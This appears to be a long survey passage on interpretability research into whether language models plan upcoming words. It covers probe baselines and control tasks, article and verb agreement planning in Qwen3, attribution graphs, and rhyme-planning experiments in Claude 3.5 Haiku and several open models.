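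*Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) compares probes trained on activations with baselines that use only the prompt. Probes predicting whether an answer would be correct beat the best baseline by 2.4 percentage points across all questions but did 2.5 points worse on the most obscure ones. Both differences were within the noise. The probes did better at predicting whether a model would refuse a question or make up an answer, beating a classifier based on word frequencies by 7.4 points. On questions about events after the model's training data ended, the margin was 9.6 points, about four times the variation between test runs. Activations can therefore improve on predictions made from a prompt's wording, but the size of the improvement depends on the property being predicted.

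A researcher can also hold the prompt fixed, as *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) does with models that pass each token through the same layers several times. Across different questions, features of the question predicted correctness about as well as the activations did. Between two answers to the same question, the activations still predicted correctness to some extent, which the question's difficulty cannot explain. However, the recordings included the first tokens of each answer, so this signal may have arisen only after the model started writing.

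### What the probe can work out for itself

A probe is itself a trained model, so a powerful one may compute the property from other information in the activation. The probe that extrapolates from a sequence of even numbers does this with very little computation.

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to measure how much a probe can learn unaided. They worked with ELMo, a language model from before transformers became standard, and trained probes to label each word with one of 45 grammatical tags, such as singular noun or past-tense verb. For the control task, they gave every word in the vocabulary a random tag and kept it the same wherever the word appeared. Nothing about the language explains these tags, so a probe can only succeed by recognising the word and memorising its label. They then defined

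selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

A probe with one hidden layer of 1,000 units scored 97.3% on the real tags and 92.8% on the random ones, a selectivity of 4.5 points. A linear probe scored 97.2% and 71.2%, a selectivity of 26 points. The larger probe's accuracy on the real tags is much weaker evidence about ELMo, because that probe could learn nearly any labelling of the words. Cutting its hidden layer to ten units lowered its score on the random tags to 80.6% and left its score on the real tags almost unchanged, at 97.2%.

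Measuring selectivity can also change which layer seems to best represent a property. Linear probes were slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but their selectivity was higher on the second (31.4 against 26). Hewitt and Liang suggest that words are easier to identify from the first layer, which helps a probe that memorises. Probe accuracy could similarly mislead researchers about the layer at which a plan forms.

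Barez and colleagues still present control tasks as a baseline for probes. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) agrees that probes need controls but objects to the way Hewitt and Liang built theirs. Their control task always gives *love* the same tag, although in real English it can be a noun or a verb. The task rewards pure memorisation and does not resemble natural language, so selectivity, the real-task score minus the control score, compares two rather different problems. It is better taken as a warning about a probe's capacity than as an exact measure of what the model represents.

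Control tasks are also hard to apply to future text. Hewitt and Liang could use the same words in training and testing, but most prompts in a planning experiment occur only once, and no probe can predict a random label for a prompt outside its training data. The researcher would have to attach the labels to something that recurs, such as the main character's name. If a probe learned to predict a random animal from the name *Lily*, that would show how much of its score on the real animals could come from memorised associations. Dong and colleagues found that their probes stopped improving at or below 128 hidden units, and at around 8 when predicting correctness. This makes it less likely that the probes were doing elaborate computation, but even a small probe can learn that a puppy often appears in stories set in a park.

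This problem is worse for the decoders in *Parascopes*. Continuation ParaScope uses the entire language model to interpret an activation, and a language model can write a plausible paragraph from very little information. Pochinkov and colleagues found that, given ten tokens of the real paragraph, their model could already infer much of what it would go on to write. They acknowledge that a sufficiently complex probe might infer plans that are not there.

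### Information the model does not use

A model may never use information that is present in its activations, even if the probe that finds it does little computation of its own. Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) demonstrated this in *Probing the Probing Paradigm* with models trained to decide whether one sentence follows from another. They built a training set in which every main verb was in the past tense, so tense could not help a model distinguish the answers. They then probed the trained models for the tense of new sentences.

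When the simplest model, which adds up a vector for each word, was trained only on the past tense, probe accuracy for tense was 82.2%. It was 82.4% when the same model was trained on an equal amount of data with mixed tenses, and guessing would give 50%. Results were similar for whether the subject and object were singular or plural. The probe results correctly show that these models represent tense, but a researcher might have concluded that the models use tense to do their task, which was impossible for those trained only on the past tense.

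Much of the information came from the word vectors, which had been pretrained on other text. When Ravichander and colleagues started from random word vectors instead, probe accuracy for tense in the simplest model fell from 83.7% to 60.1%. That was still above chance, and in artificial tasks the models encoded even properties that varied as pure noise. The models were small and none was a transformer, but transformers can also acquire information that has no use at a given position, through the circuit sharing that Rofin and colleagues found. *Internal Planning in Language Models* similarly cautions, based on its probing experiments, that the link between probe performance and the flow of information is blurred.

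Hanna and Ameisen applied this objection to response planning by repeating the animal experiment. They took the opening sentences of 1,000 children's stories, asked each model to continue with one sentence introducing a new animal, and kept the cases with the four most common animals, usually 600 or more. They then trained probes with 64 hidden units on the activation at the last token of the prompt. They scored the probes by F1, which combines the share of a probe's guesses that are right with the share of true cases it finds, and has a maximum of 1. On Llama 3 8B, one of the models in the original work, the probes scored 0.6 to 0.7 at every layer but the first, similar to what Dong and colleagues had found. Probes on two of the Qwen3 models scored near 0.6, and those on the others stayed below 0.5.

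Next they tested whether the models used this information. They paired each prompt with another that had led to a different animal, and copied the second prompt's activations onto the last token of the first prompt at every layer. If the choice of animal was stored there, the model should have written the second prompt's animal. It did so in fewer than 10% of cases in every model, and the animal changed at all in fewer than 30%. Llama 3 8B responded more than the other models, but the switch was still rare.

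This result counts strongly against the claim that the activation at the end of the prompt fixes the animal. The patch replaced everything at that position, including anything the probe might have missed, and the model still usually wrote the same animal. The model could still attend to the original opening sentence, so it may have chosen the animal from the setting and characters only when it reached the point of naming it. The test does not rule out a choice stored across several positions in the prompt. Hanna and Ameisen partly concede this when they note that a strong effect might require changing all the relevant features. Since the instruction after the opening sentence was always the same, a researcher could patch all its tokens together and see whether the animal changed.

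Dong and colleagues wrote that whether these representations influence generation "requires further investigation", and named their causal relationship to the eventual response as a primary challenge for future work. Later evidence from the animal task mostly suggests that the representations do not influence generation. The other five properties have not been tested in this way. The answer to a multiple-choice question may behave differently from an incidental animal, because the model can often work out the answer from the question before it writes any reasoning.

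Hanna and Ameisen also doubt that the animal meets their requirement of backward planning. In one of their stories, Mia and her father are polishing the car when "a small, curious fox darted into the garage". *Squirrel* or *puppy* would also have fit the words before *fox*, so nothing in those words suggests that the model was preparing for it. Hanna and Ameisen judged this by reading the stories, without intervening on the words before the animal. An intervention could be informative only in a task where the later word restricts the words that can precede it.

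## Planned words that shape the words before them

In English, the choice between *a* and *an* depends on the next word, and Hanna and Ameisen built their main experiments on this choice. They used five sizes of Qwen3, Alibaba's open model family, from 0.6 billion to 14 billion parameters.

### Choosing *an* before *accountant*

One prompt gives a completed example, *Someone who studies living organisms is a biologist*, and then ends with *Someone who handles financial records is*. The example is included because without one the models did not follow the pattern. Qwen3 14B continues with *an*, although the example used *a*.

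To find out why, Hanna and Ameisen traced the *an* back through the model's transcoder features. At the word *is*, features that stand for *accountant* are already active. They activate features that raise the score of the word's opening letters, *acc*. These activate features for writing an article, which raise the score of *an*. The *accountant* features seem to be ordinary ones that represent the word, so nothing about them marks them as a plan. The evidence for a plan is that they are active two tokens before the word and affect the article in between. Two tokens is the shortest distance that Hanna and Ameisen's definition of planning allows.

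The full test set contained 458 descriptions of professions and everyday objects, of which 353 called for *a* and 105 for *an*. A model that always wrote *a* would be right 77% of the time, so Hanna and Ameisen measured recall separately for each article, as the share of descriptions calling for that article in which the model wrote it. Recall of *a* was above 0.8 at every model size. The two smallest models never wrote *an*, the model with 4 billion weights sometimes did, the 8-billion model did so more often, and the 14-billion model reached a recall above 0.8. Versions of the models without instruction training did slightly better on *an*, so the ability does not come from that training.

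When Hanna and Ameisen supplied the correct article, all the models, including the smaller ones, produced the intended noun more than 60% of the time, and the larger ones did so more than 80% of the time. After the wrong article, the best models still produced the intended noun in 30% to 40% of cases, resulting in phrases like *a accountant*.

Hanna and Ameisen then tested whether the *accountant* features cause the *an*. To find such features in every example, they counted a feature as a planning feature if it was active at *is* and either raised the score of the planned word or had that word in five of the ten texts that activated it most. Where a model had chosen the right article, they set its planning features to zero, and the probability of *an* fell in the examples that needed it. Where a model had chosen wrongly, they multiplied the features by five, and the probability of *an* rose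 sharply. Examples that needed *a* barely changed in either test. This makes sense if the models write *a* by default and need the planned word only to switch to *an*.

As a control, they changed the same number of randomly chosen features at the same token. Setting these to zero sometimes did harm, but multiplying them by five didn't help.

The amplification also worked in the models with 4 and 8 billion weights, which suggests that they have much the same mechanism as the largest model but often fail to activate it. When these models got an *an* example wrong, far fewer planning features were active than when they got one right. The 14-billion-weight model had many of these features active in both cases.

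A simpler possible explanation is that the vector an *accountant* feature adds to the residual stream itself raises the score of *an*, because *accountant* so often follows *an*. Combined with a mechanism that raises both articles, this would produce the right article without any intermediate step. Hanna and Ameisen tested this by changing the planning features while freezing all the others, so that only the direct effect on the output remained. Zeroing the planning features then did less harm, and multiplying them by five lowered the probability of the right article as often as it raised it. Much of the influence must therefore pass through other features, probably those for writing *a* or *an*.

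This test rules out a mere association between the two words at the output. The model may still have learned an association one stage earlier, in which *accountant* features activate *an* features. Such an association counts as backward planning under the strict definition, though of a very modest kind.

These tests also measured only the article, not whether the model went on to write *accountant*. Hanna and Ameisen tested the noun in a separate experiment, amplifying planning features while the models continued children's stories. The models often wrote the planned word but seldom put *a* or *an* in front of it. The same features can therefore make a model write a word without first writing an article for it, and they seem to affect the article only when the context already calls for one.

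### Agreement in other tasks

*An accountant* is such a common phrase that a model might treat it as a single unit, and writing *an* would then only be the start of that unit. Hanna and Ameisen answer this objection with a task in which the model must subtract before it can choose a verb. A typical prompt reads *At first there were 2 cats. Then, 1 went away. Now, there*, and the model has to write *is* or *are* before it writes the number. A model is much less likely to store *is 1* as a unit.

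Across 360 such problems, every model did well when the answer called for *are*. When it called for *is*, the two smallest models failed, the model with 4 billion weights scored just below chance, and those with 8 billion or more were always right. The small models could do the subtraction, since they wrote the correct number after either verb, producing sentences like *there are 1 dog*. When Hanna and Ameisen gave the 14-billion model the wrong verb, it often changed the number to match instead, typically writing *1* after *is*.

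The mechanism resembled the one for articles. Features for the number 1 activated features that raised the probability of *is*. Setting them to zero usually lowered that probability, and multiplying them by five raised it. Hanna and Ameisen found features for 1 most often, features for 2 and 3 less often, and features for higher numbers least often. They could not tell whether the models lack features for the higher numbers or the transcoders had missed them.

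The result in Spanish was weaker. After *El animal marino con ocho tentáculos es* ("the sea animal with eight tentacles is"), the model should write *el* because the answer, *pulpo*, is masculine. In a test of 411 nouns, recall of the feminine article *la* improved with model size but never exceeded 0.6. There were few planning features, so changing them had little effect. Some of them responded to the English word for the object, and English nouns have no grammatical gender. Hanna and Ameisen suspect that Qwen3 is not very capable in Spanish. If so, the result is weak evidence about whether a model fluent in Spanish would plan its articles.

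Hanna and Ameisen had more success in Chinese, which puts a measure word between a number and a noun, somewhat like *loaf* in *one loaf of bread*. Horses, paintings and stars each take a different one. They wrote ten sentences that stop just before the measure word, then suppressed one sentence's planning features and inserted another's. The model switched to the other sentence's measure word in 20% to 52.2% of cases, and larger models generally switched more often. Freezing the intermediate features cut the effect by about half. Ten sentences is a small sample, but the result shows that the effect is not confined to English.

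### How an attribution graph is built

In all these tasks, the planned word comes almost immediately after the word it affects. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) studied a case with a longer gap, a rhyming couplet completed by Claude 3.5 Haiku, a lightweight commercial model that Anthropic released in October 2024. They began with an attribution graph, a diagram of how strongly each feature influenced the others while the model processed one prompt. Hanna and Ameisen also used attribution graphs, and Ameisen worked on both projects, so the results are not fully independent.

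Tracing influence through a transformer is difficult because its parts respond nonlinearly, meaning that doubling an input need not double the output. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, get around this for one prompt at a time. They first train a cross-layer transcoder. Because each feature can write to its own layer and every later one, the transcoder's estimate of the MLP output at layer ℓ is a sum over that layer and all earlier ones:

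*ŷ*(ℓ) = Σ *W*dec(ℓ′ → ℓ) *a*(ℓ′), for ℓ′ = 1, …, ℓ

Here *a*(ℓ′) lists the activations of the features at layer ℓ′, and *W*dec(ℓ′ → ℓ) turns them into a contribution to layer ℓ. The transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku had 30 million features.

Replacing the MLPs with these features gives only a rough copy of the model. Ameisen and colleagues checked this on a smaller research model with 18 layers, using tokens that the original had predicted correctly but with less than 80% confidence. The copy with the largest transcoder chose the same token half the time. To study a particular prompt, they therefore add back whatever the transcoder missed, as an error term at each layer and position. They also freeze the attention weights and the normalisation factors at the values they had when the original model read the prompt. The copy's output now matches the original exactly, and the input to each feature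 is a plain sum of contributions from earlier features, token vectors and error terms. Feature *s* contributes to feature *t* the amount

*A*(*s* → *t*) = *a*(*s*) × *w*(*s* → *t*)

where *a*(*s*) is the activation of *s* and *w*(*s* → *t*) is the strength of the connection on this prompt. If a feature for the sound of *it* has an activation of 4, and its connection to a *rabbit* feature has a strength of 0.5, it adds 2 to the *rabbit* feature's input.

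About a hundred features are active at each token, and even a short prompt can produce millions of connections. The software keeps the features and connections that most influence the output word. This typically removes nine in ten features, while the amount of behaviour explained falls by only 20%. Researchers then inspect the remaining features and group similar ones by hand.

Because the attention weights are frozen, the graph can show that information moved from one token to another, but not why the model attended to the token that held it. Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues later added that explanation to the graphs in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (2025).

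A matching output also doesn't guarantee that the original model produces it in the same way. Lindsey and colleagues therefore treat each graph as a source of hypotheses, which they test by changing features in the original model. They finish labeling and grouping features before measuring the effects. They hold the changed values fixed up to a chosen layer, which makes some of the changes in other features agree with the graph by construction, so they give most weight to changes in what the model writes.

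### *Rabbit* and *habit* on the newline

Lindsey and colleagues gave Claude the heading *A rhyming couplet:* and the line *He saw a carrot and had to grab it*. Taking the most probable token at each step, Claude wrote *His hunger was like a starving rabbit*. It could have improvised this line, ignoring the rhyme until it had to choose the last word. According to Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), the researchers had set out to show that the model did not plan ahead.

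The graph for *rabbit* instead leads back to the newline, the token between the two lines, which Claude processes before writing any of the second line. Features active at *it* activate features for words that rhyme with *it*, which then activate features for two candidate words, *rabbit* and *habit*, on the newline. When Claude reaches *starving*, these candidate features influence features for writing *rabbit*, which raise that word's score.

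The *rabbit* features alone would not be strong evidence of a plan, because a line about a carrot may well activate them without one. Lindsey and colleagues therefore changed the features on the newline, kept the wording up to *starving* the same each time, and recorded how Claude finished the line. They suppressed features by multiplying them by −10 or −15 and injected others at similarly high strengths.

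| Change on the newline | Most probable endings |
|---|---|
| None | *rabbit* 81%, *habit* 19% |
| Suppress *rabbit* | *habit* 95%, *rabbit* 2% |
| Suppress *rabbit* and *habit* | *crab, it* 7%, *rat* 6%, *bandit* 3% |
| Suppress both and inject *green* | *green* 17%, *gremlin green* 14%, *rat's green* 10% |
| Suppress the rhyme with *it* | *jaguar* 35%, *cobra* 21% |
| Suppress the rhyme with *it* and inject a rhyme with *ee* | *chimpanzee* 42%, *flea* 10%, *monkey* 9% |

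The words up to *starving* stayed the same, so the change on the newline cannot have reached the last word by altering the words in between. Claude's attention must have carried the information from the newline to the end of the line. A model that only counts in twos would fail this check.

The planned word could also override the sense of the line. With *rabbit* suppressed, Claude nearly always wrote *habit*, although a starving habit makes little sense. With the rhyme suppressed, it chose animals that could be starving but don't rhyme with *grab it*, so the sound features affect the ending separately from the line's meaning. However, multiplying a feature by −10 pushes it far outside its normal range, so the percentages show that these features can control the ending, but not how much they normally contribute.

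Lindsey and colleagues then repeated the *green* intervention at each token in turn. It affected the last word only at the newline, which they call the planning site. Suppressing *rabbit* and *habit* was unlikely to work elsewhere, because those features are active only there. The failure of injecting *green* at other tokens is more informative, because if any late signal for the word were enough, injecting it closer to the end of the line should have worked at least as well. In this couplet, at least, the ending depends on what is stored at one particular token.

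### Writing towards the rhyme

The *rabbit* features show backward planning only if they also affect the words before *rabbit*. Lindsey and colleagues made a second graph for the word *like*. The same *rabbit* features on the newline activated features for comparisons that end in a noun, and these raised the score of *like*. When the researchers suppressed the *rabbit* features and let Claude continue from *His hunger was*, it wrote *a powerful habit* instead of *like a starving rabbit*, changing the words before the rhyme to suit the new ending.

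This test kept the words *His hunger was* the same, so it cannot show that the planned word influenced the start of the line. The definition of planning in *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (2025) requires the planned word's representation to influence every token leading up to that word, including those at the start of the line. Hanna and Ameisen's definition requires only that the representation cause a context in which the planned word fits.

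Lindsey and colleagues also had Claude rewrite the whole second line, drawing 500 samples for each intervention. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* reports that with no intervention, 34% of the lines ended in *habit*, 34% in *it* and 22% in *rabbit*. After the *green* intervention, 73% ended in *green*, and the openings changed too, in lines such as *evaded the farmer, so youthful and green*. Claude ends the line in *rabbit* when it always takes the most probable token, but it did so in fewer than a quarter of the unmodified samples. The candidates on the newline therefore seem to make certain endings likely without committing Claude to any of them.

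To test this on other poems, the researchers injected the *rabbit* and *green* features in a random sample of 25. Claude ended its line with the injected word in 70% of cases. After *The silver moon casts its gentle light*, for example, it had originally written *Illuminating the peaceful night*. With *green* injected, it wrote *Upon the meadow's verdant green*, and with *rabbit* injected, *Illuminating the path of a lone white rabbit*. One of the lines listed as successes ends in *hare*, so the scoring may have been a little lenient.

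The 25 poems show that Claude can write towards a word that researchers have supplied. Suppressing the *rabbit* features is better evidence that it does this without being given a word, because Claude had activated those features itself. However, Lindsey and colleagues show this in detail for only one couplet. In the same work, they found Claude working backwards from a user's suggested answer to a maths problem.

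An injected word might also act partly as a topic. Some of the sampled lines that don't end in *green* still mention it, as in *delighted by its orange-green sheen*. A feature that makes the whole line more about green would change both its earlier words and its ending, even if Claude had not chosen the earlier words to lead up to the ending. To test this, one could take a line written under the intervention, remove its last word and let the unmodified model finish it. If the earlier words lead up to *green*, the model should write *green* more often after them than after the original line with its last word removed. The change from *like a starving* to *a powerful* is harder to explain as a change of topic, since *powerful* describes a habit well but otherwise has little to do with habits.

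### How far ahead the rhyme is

The couplet shows planning over one line of verse. *Rabbit* is the seventh word after the newline, so the plan affects a word about seven tokens ahead. The exact number depends on how Claude's tokenizer splits the line into tokens. For example, it marks capital letters with separate tokens, which would add one for *His*. The demonstrated effect on an earlier word covers less distance, because *like* comes three words before the rhyme. In the examples from the 25 poems, the lines that end in an injected word are five to twelve words long.

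These distances depend heavily on the form of the poem. Claude represents the candidate rhymes on the newline and must end the next line with one of them, so a longer line would increase the distance even if the planning were no more difficult. Lindsey and colleagues did not show Claude preparing a rhyme two lines ahead or planning a whole poem. In its summary, Anthropic calls the result powerful evidence that models trained to write one word at a time "may think on much longer horizons". The couplet is evidence of planning seven words ahead, but not of planning over a paragraph or a conversation.

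It is also unclear how often Claude plans its rhymes. Lindsey and colleagues found features for planned words in about half the poems they examined. In the other half, either the transcoder had no features for the planned words or Claude had not planned any. The graphs gave them a satisfying explanation for about a quarter of all the prompts they tried. They describe their published cases as a biased sample and as existence proofs, which show that a mechanism operates in a particular context but not how common it is.

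The main problem with an imperfect transcoder is that the graphs may leave things out. The interventions change the original model, so their effects on its output are real even if the graph that suggested them is incomplete. But the researchers can change only the features the transcoder identifies, and it could miss a plan spread over many weak features or stored in some other form.

Claude 3.5 Haiku and the tools Lindsey and colleagues used to study it are proprietary, so outside researchers cannot repeat the experiment on that model. In *What Is the Minimum Architecture for Prolepsis?*, Jacopin (2026) says the finding remains a single-lab observation until others reproduce it on independently trained models. Results from open models are mixed. Jacopin found that the newline had no causal effect in the two small models tested, while Maar and colleagues found that it had a pronounced effect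 in Gemma 2 9B and Gemma 3 27B.

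## Rhyme planning tested in open models

Studies of rhyme planning in open models have reached conflicting conclusions. Maar and colleagues call implicit planning universal in language models with at least one billion parameters. Hanna and Ameisen found that even a model with 14 billion parameters seldom plans far ahead when it completes a couplet. Much of the conflict arises because only some of the experiments rule out a simpler way of producing a rhyme.

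### Rhyming by looking back

A model could write a rhyming couplet without planning the rhyme. Given the line *The house was built with sturdy, reddish brick*, it could write *And stood for years, enduring every* without representing anything about how the line will end. It could then attend back to *brick*, pick up the sound *-ick* and finish with *trick*.

Hanna and Ameisen traced a mechanism much like this in Qwen3. They took 985 first lines that Qwen3 32B had written on 43 topics and had five smaller Qwen3 models complete the couplets. The 14-billion-parameter model rhymed about 60% of the time, or 80% if words with only matching vowels counted, such as *craze* and *page*. They then built attribution graphs for up to 100 of each model's rhyming couplets. The larger models show little sign of planning at the start of the second line. Later in the line, features for the approaching end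 of a line of verse become active and make the model attend to the end of the first line. This brings features for the rhyme sound into the second line, where they stay active until the model writes a word that fits.

A model that works this way can look as if it plans. If a researcher changes the activation at *brick* to resemble *rain*, the model will find the new sound when it looks back and end its line to match. Forcing the original words back into the middle of the line exposes a model that only counts in twos, but it would not help here because the model could still read the altered activation.

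Two other kinds of evidence are more informative. The newline after *brick* has no sound of its own, so if changing the model's activations there changes the rhyme, the model must have stored information about the rhyme there before starting the second line. However, it could have just copied a sound to the newline and looked back at it when it needed a rhyme. The words before the rhyme are stronger evidence if they suit it, because a model that looks back only when it needs a rhyme has no reason to choose them that way.

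### Changing the rhyme from the end of the first line

Maar and colleagues tested 23 base and instruction-tuned models with 1 to 32 billion weights from the Gemma 2, Gemma 3, Qwen3 and Llama 3 families. They chose ten rhyme sounds and had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write 105 first lines for each, setting aside 20 per sound for testing. They steered at a single token, either the last word of the first line or the newline, using the layer and position where steering worked best.

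In almost every model, steering produced the target rhyme about as often as the model rhymed correctly without steering. The exceptions were the base versions of Gemma 3 1B and Llama 3.2 3B, which rhymed poorly even without steering. For example, after *Whispers of freedom found in a bird's wing*, Gemma 2 9B normally continued *Soaring above where true joy will sing*. When steered towards *-ight*, it wrote *Soaring above bathed in a golden light*.

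Hanna and Ameisen ran a similar experiment using transcoder features. At the end of the first line, they multiplied the features for its rhyme by −3 and added features from a couplet with a different rhyme at seven times their usual strength. The models with 8 and 14 billion weights then produced the new rhyme about 40% of the time, or up to 60% if matching vowels counted as a rhyme. The intervention worked fairly well, given that even the best of them rhymed only about 60% of the time without steering.

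Ma and Rui used activation patching on 14 models, the largest with 70 billion weights. They wrote five pairs of first lines that differed only in the last word, such as *She felt a sudden sense of fright* and the same line ending in *fear*. They copied activations from one line of a pair into the other and sampled 20 continuations per pair. When they replaced the activation at *fright* with the one at *fear*, one continuation read *and hoped that someone would appear*.

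All three interventions show that models use the first line's rhyme word when they end the second line, but a model could do this by looking back at that word, without planning ahead. Maar and colleagues found two attention heads in Gemma 2 9B that carry much of the information about the rhyme word. The heads attend to the rhyme word and the newline throughout the second line, but they contribute significantly to the prediction only at certain points, usually near the end. In four couplets, copying the heads' steered outputs into an unsteered run reproduced 59% to 93% of the effect of steering. These results are consistent with looking back for a rhyme as well as with carrying out a rhyme plan, which is how Maar and colleagues describe what the heads do.

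### Whether the newline holds the rhyme

Ma and Rui first trained linear probes on 1,000 couplets to predict, from the newline between the two lines, the word that would end the second line, on average eight tokens later. In ordinary prose, their probes had predicted tokens that far ahead no better than token frequencies did. In couplets, the probes did well at the newline, and in the larger models they did much better there than at the first token of the second line. In Gemma 3, this gap grew from 11 percentage points at 1 billion weights to 38 at 27 billion. In Qwen3 and Llama 3, the largest model in each family had a clear gap, while models with up to 8 billion weights did not.

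Only one of the models used this information. The table shows how often some of the models switched to the other line's rhyme when Ma and Rui replaced one token's activations at every layer.

| Model | Rhyme word patched | Newline patched |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 0.6B | 1% | 7% |
| Qwen3 8B | 53% | 2% |
| Qwen3 32B | 76% | 1% |
| Gemma 3 1B | 37% | 1% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 90% | 0% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 85% | 67% |
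| Llama 3 8B | 79% | 0% |
| Llama 3 70B | 75% | 2% |

Patching one layer at a time showed where rhyme information moves from the rhyme word to the newline in Gemma 3 27B. In the early layers, patching the rhyme word changes the rhyme of the continuation, but this largely stops working around layer 30. Patching the newline starts to change the rhyme at about the same depth and has the most effect at layer 33, where 63% of continuations take the new rhyme. The 95% confidence interval is wide (48% to 78%) because the test used only five pairs of lines.

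Ma and Rui traced the transfer to five attention heads in layers 28 and 30. At the newline, three of these heads give at least 95% of their attention to the rhyme word. To test the five heads alone, Ma and Rui replaced the activation at the rhyme word and recorded the heads' outputs at the newline. When they inserted only those outputs into an otherwise unchanged run, 57% of the continuations took the new rhyme. That is about 90% of the peak from replacing the whole newline activation, although the small sample makes this fraction uncertain. The same test with randomly chosen heads had no effect.

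Maar and colleagues likewise found that steering at the newline had a pronounced effect only in Gemma 2 9B and Gemma 3 27B. This agrees with Ma and Rui's results, since they did not test Gemma 2. Maar and colleagues also examined a feature in Gemma 2 9B that responds to words rhyming with *night*. It came from a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that resembles a transcoder but reconstructs a single activation instead of imitating an MLP block. The feature was also active on the newline after the first line of a couplet with that rhyme, but not after the second line, when no other rhyme was due. A similar feature in Llama 3.1 8B was not particularly active on the newline.

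The newlines in these models may carry less information than Claude's did. They seem to represent a rhyme sound more strongly than a particular word. The five heads in Gemma 3 27B copy information from a word already in the text, whereas Claude's newline had features for particular words Claude might write. Maar and colleagues used a first line that fitted both *night* and *light*, and steered at the newline towards one or the other. They could change the probability of a given word by at most 20 percentage points in Gemma 2 9B and 50 in Gemma 3 27B, less than they could change the rhyme sound.

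Jacopin (2026), in *Planning or Improvisation?*, looked for the newline effect in four smaller models with 0.6 to 2.6 billion weights. Much of this work used cross-layer transcoders, as the Claude experiment had. Lindsey and colleagues had found their features by tracing back from a word Claude wrote, but Jacopin lacked software that could do this with the open transcoders on a consumer graphics card. Jacopin instead searched all the features for ones whose output vectors raise the scores of rhyming words. This search favours features that make the model write a word immediately, and it can miss features that represent a word for later use.

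The steering results reflect this. When the prompt stopped just before the rhyme, steering the features worked only at the last token or the one before it, and it changed the text in two of the seven combinations of model, transcoder and rhyme. When the prompt stopped at the newline, Gemma 2 2B had to write the whole line. Injecting *around* at the newline made it the first word of the line in 703 of 720 samples, but did not reliably increase the number of lines that rhymed with *around*. One typical line was *Around the beach he soon found out*, which keeps the poem's original rhyme.

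Jacopin then used activation patching, which does not depend on finding the right features. The poems in each pair were identical through the third line except for that line's last word. Jacopin copied the newline's activations at every layer from a source poem into the other poem and had Gemma 2 2B write the fourth line. The new line used the source poem's rhyme in 11 of 1,260 samples, compared with 4 without patching. A difference that large would arise by chance about one time in eight. Jacopin calculated that the experiment could have detected a rate of 1.4%.

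The newline activations differed between the two poems, so they carried some information about the preceding word, but Gemma 2 2B made no detectable use of it for the rhyme. However, even without patching, the model kept the original rhyme in only 28% of lines. Llama 3.2 1B rhymed too rarely on these poems to be worth testing. Jacopin concludes that a plan at the newline was "not recovered" in models of this size, a weaker claim than saying they have none.

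### Whether the earlier words lead up to the rhyme

The regeneration test is Maar and colleagues' best evidence against the looking-back explanation. After a model wrote a couplet, they deleted the first line and the last word of the second, then asked the model to supply a new last word. Given only *And stood for years, enduring every*, the model cannot look back at *brick* in the deleted line. If it still chooses a word ending in *-ick* more often than chance, something in the remaining words must make that ending more likely. They estimated chance by measuring how often the model produced rhyme sounds that did not belong to the couplet.

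All 23 models beat this baseline. Lines written under steering led to the target rhyme about as often as ordinary lines led to their own. Steering had therefore changed the words before the rhyme to suit the new ending. This is good evidence that the models do more than look up a rhyme when they reach the end of the line.

The test is weaker evidence of planning over a whole line because it removes only the last word. A model could pass by looking back shortly before the end and writing *bathed in a golden* before *light*, without preparing a rhyme during the first half of the line. The two heads in Gemma 2 9B, which matter mostly near the end of the line, would allow this. Deleting the last two, three or four words and having the model complete the line again would better show how early the preparation starts.

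The topic of the poem may also explain some of the result. A first line that ends in *night* is often about the night, and a second line about stars may make *light* a likely ending even without a rhyme. Steering partly addresses this, since the first line then ends in a different rhyme from the one the vector promotes. But a vector averaged over lines ending in *night*, *bright* and *light* may encode some of their shared subject as well as their sound.

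Hanna and Ameisen reached a different conclusion with another test. They took each couplet's original second line and one the model had written while steered towards a new rhyme, and removed the last word from both. The model then completed both lines while steered towards the new rhyme. If it had prepared the steered line for that rhyme, it should have ended that line with it more often than the original line, but it did so about equally often for both. Without steering, it completed the steered line with the original rhyme nearly 60% of the time. Steering had changed words in the middle of the line, but those changes did not make the new rhyme more likely.

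Both results could be correct. In Hanna and Ameisen's test, the model could still attend to the first line, which may have hidden a weak preference created by the words of the second line. Maar and colleagues removed the first line, making their test more sensitive to such a preference. They also included Qwen3 models, so model family doesn't explain the disagreement. Beating chance shows that the second line's words have some influence, but this is limited evidence that planning is universal. Hanna and Ameisen say that their results for the two larger models lean towards backward planning but don't establish it.

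*Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* applies a stricter test to individual features in Gemma 2 2B. For a feature to count as planning, its output vector had to favour a later word. Subtracting the feature at an earlier position also had to remove that word from the text and change both the next token and at least one token in between. If features for a word had an effect only just before the model wrote it, the researchers called this improvisation.

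They gave the instruction-tuned version the same line about a carrot that Claude had completed, and it answered *A tasty treat, a crunchy habit*. No features met both requirements. Features for *habit* affected the output only at the last word, where the model seemed to combine sounds such as *t* with the idea of compulsion in *had to grab it*. The result comes from only one poem, but it agrees with Jacopin's experiments on the base version of the same model.

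### Tests outside verse

Some of the same researchers also looked for planning in prose, questions and code, where there is no earlier rhyme word for a model to use. In a few of the couplets, Hanna and Ameisen had found features for one particular upcoming word, such as *night* before *in the night*. They used these features to steer Qwen3 models on 100 passages from TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories. They checked whether the continuation contained the word, whether it made sense, and whether its wording had changed to lead up to the word.

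The models often wrote the chosen word. The larger ones sometimes built a suitable phrase around it, such as *had a recurring dream*, but few continuations met all three conditions. The results also depended on steering strength, and the features appeared in only a small minority of couplets. Hanna and Ameisen call the features candidates for local planning, over a short phrase but not a whole line.

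Maar and colleagues tested question answering in all 23 models. They chose pairs of nouns that take different articles, such as *eye* and *heart*, and used 13 questions about each noun to make steering vectors. They added a vector at or next to the question mark of a new question. Steering towards *heart* made models write *a* more often and *an* less often before they wrote the noun. When a question strongly suggested one noun, steering towards the other produced that other noun much less often than asking about it directly did.

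The change of article is evidence of backward planning, but the vector might have changed the article directly. The vector contains everything that differs on average between questions answered with *an eye* and questions answered with *a heart*, which could include preparation for the article. The model might then have produced a noun to fit the article it had already written.

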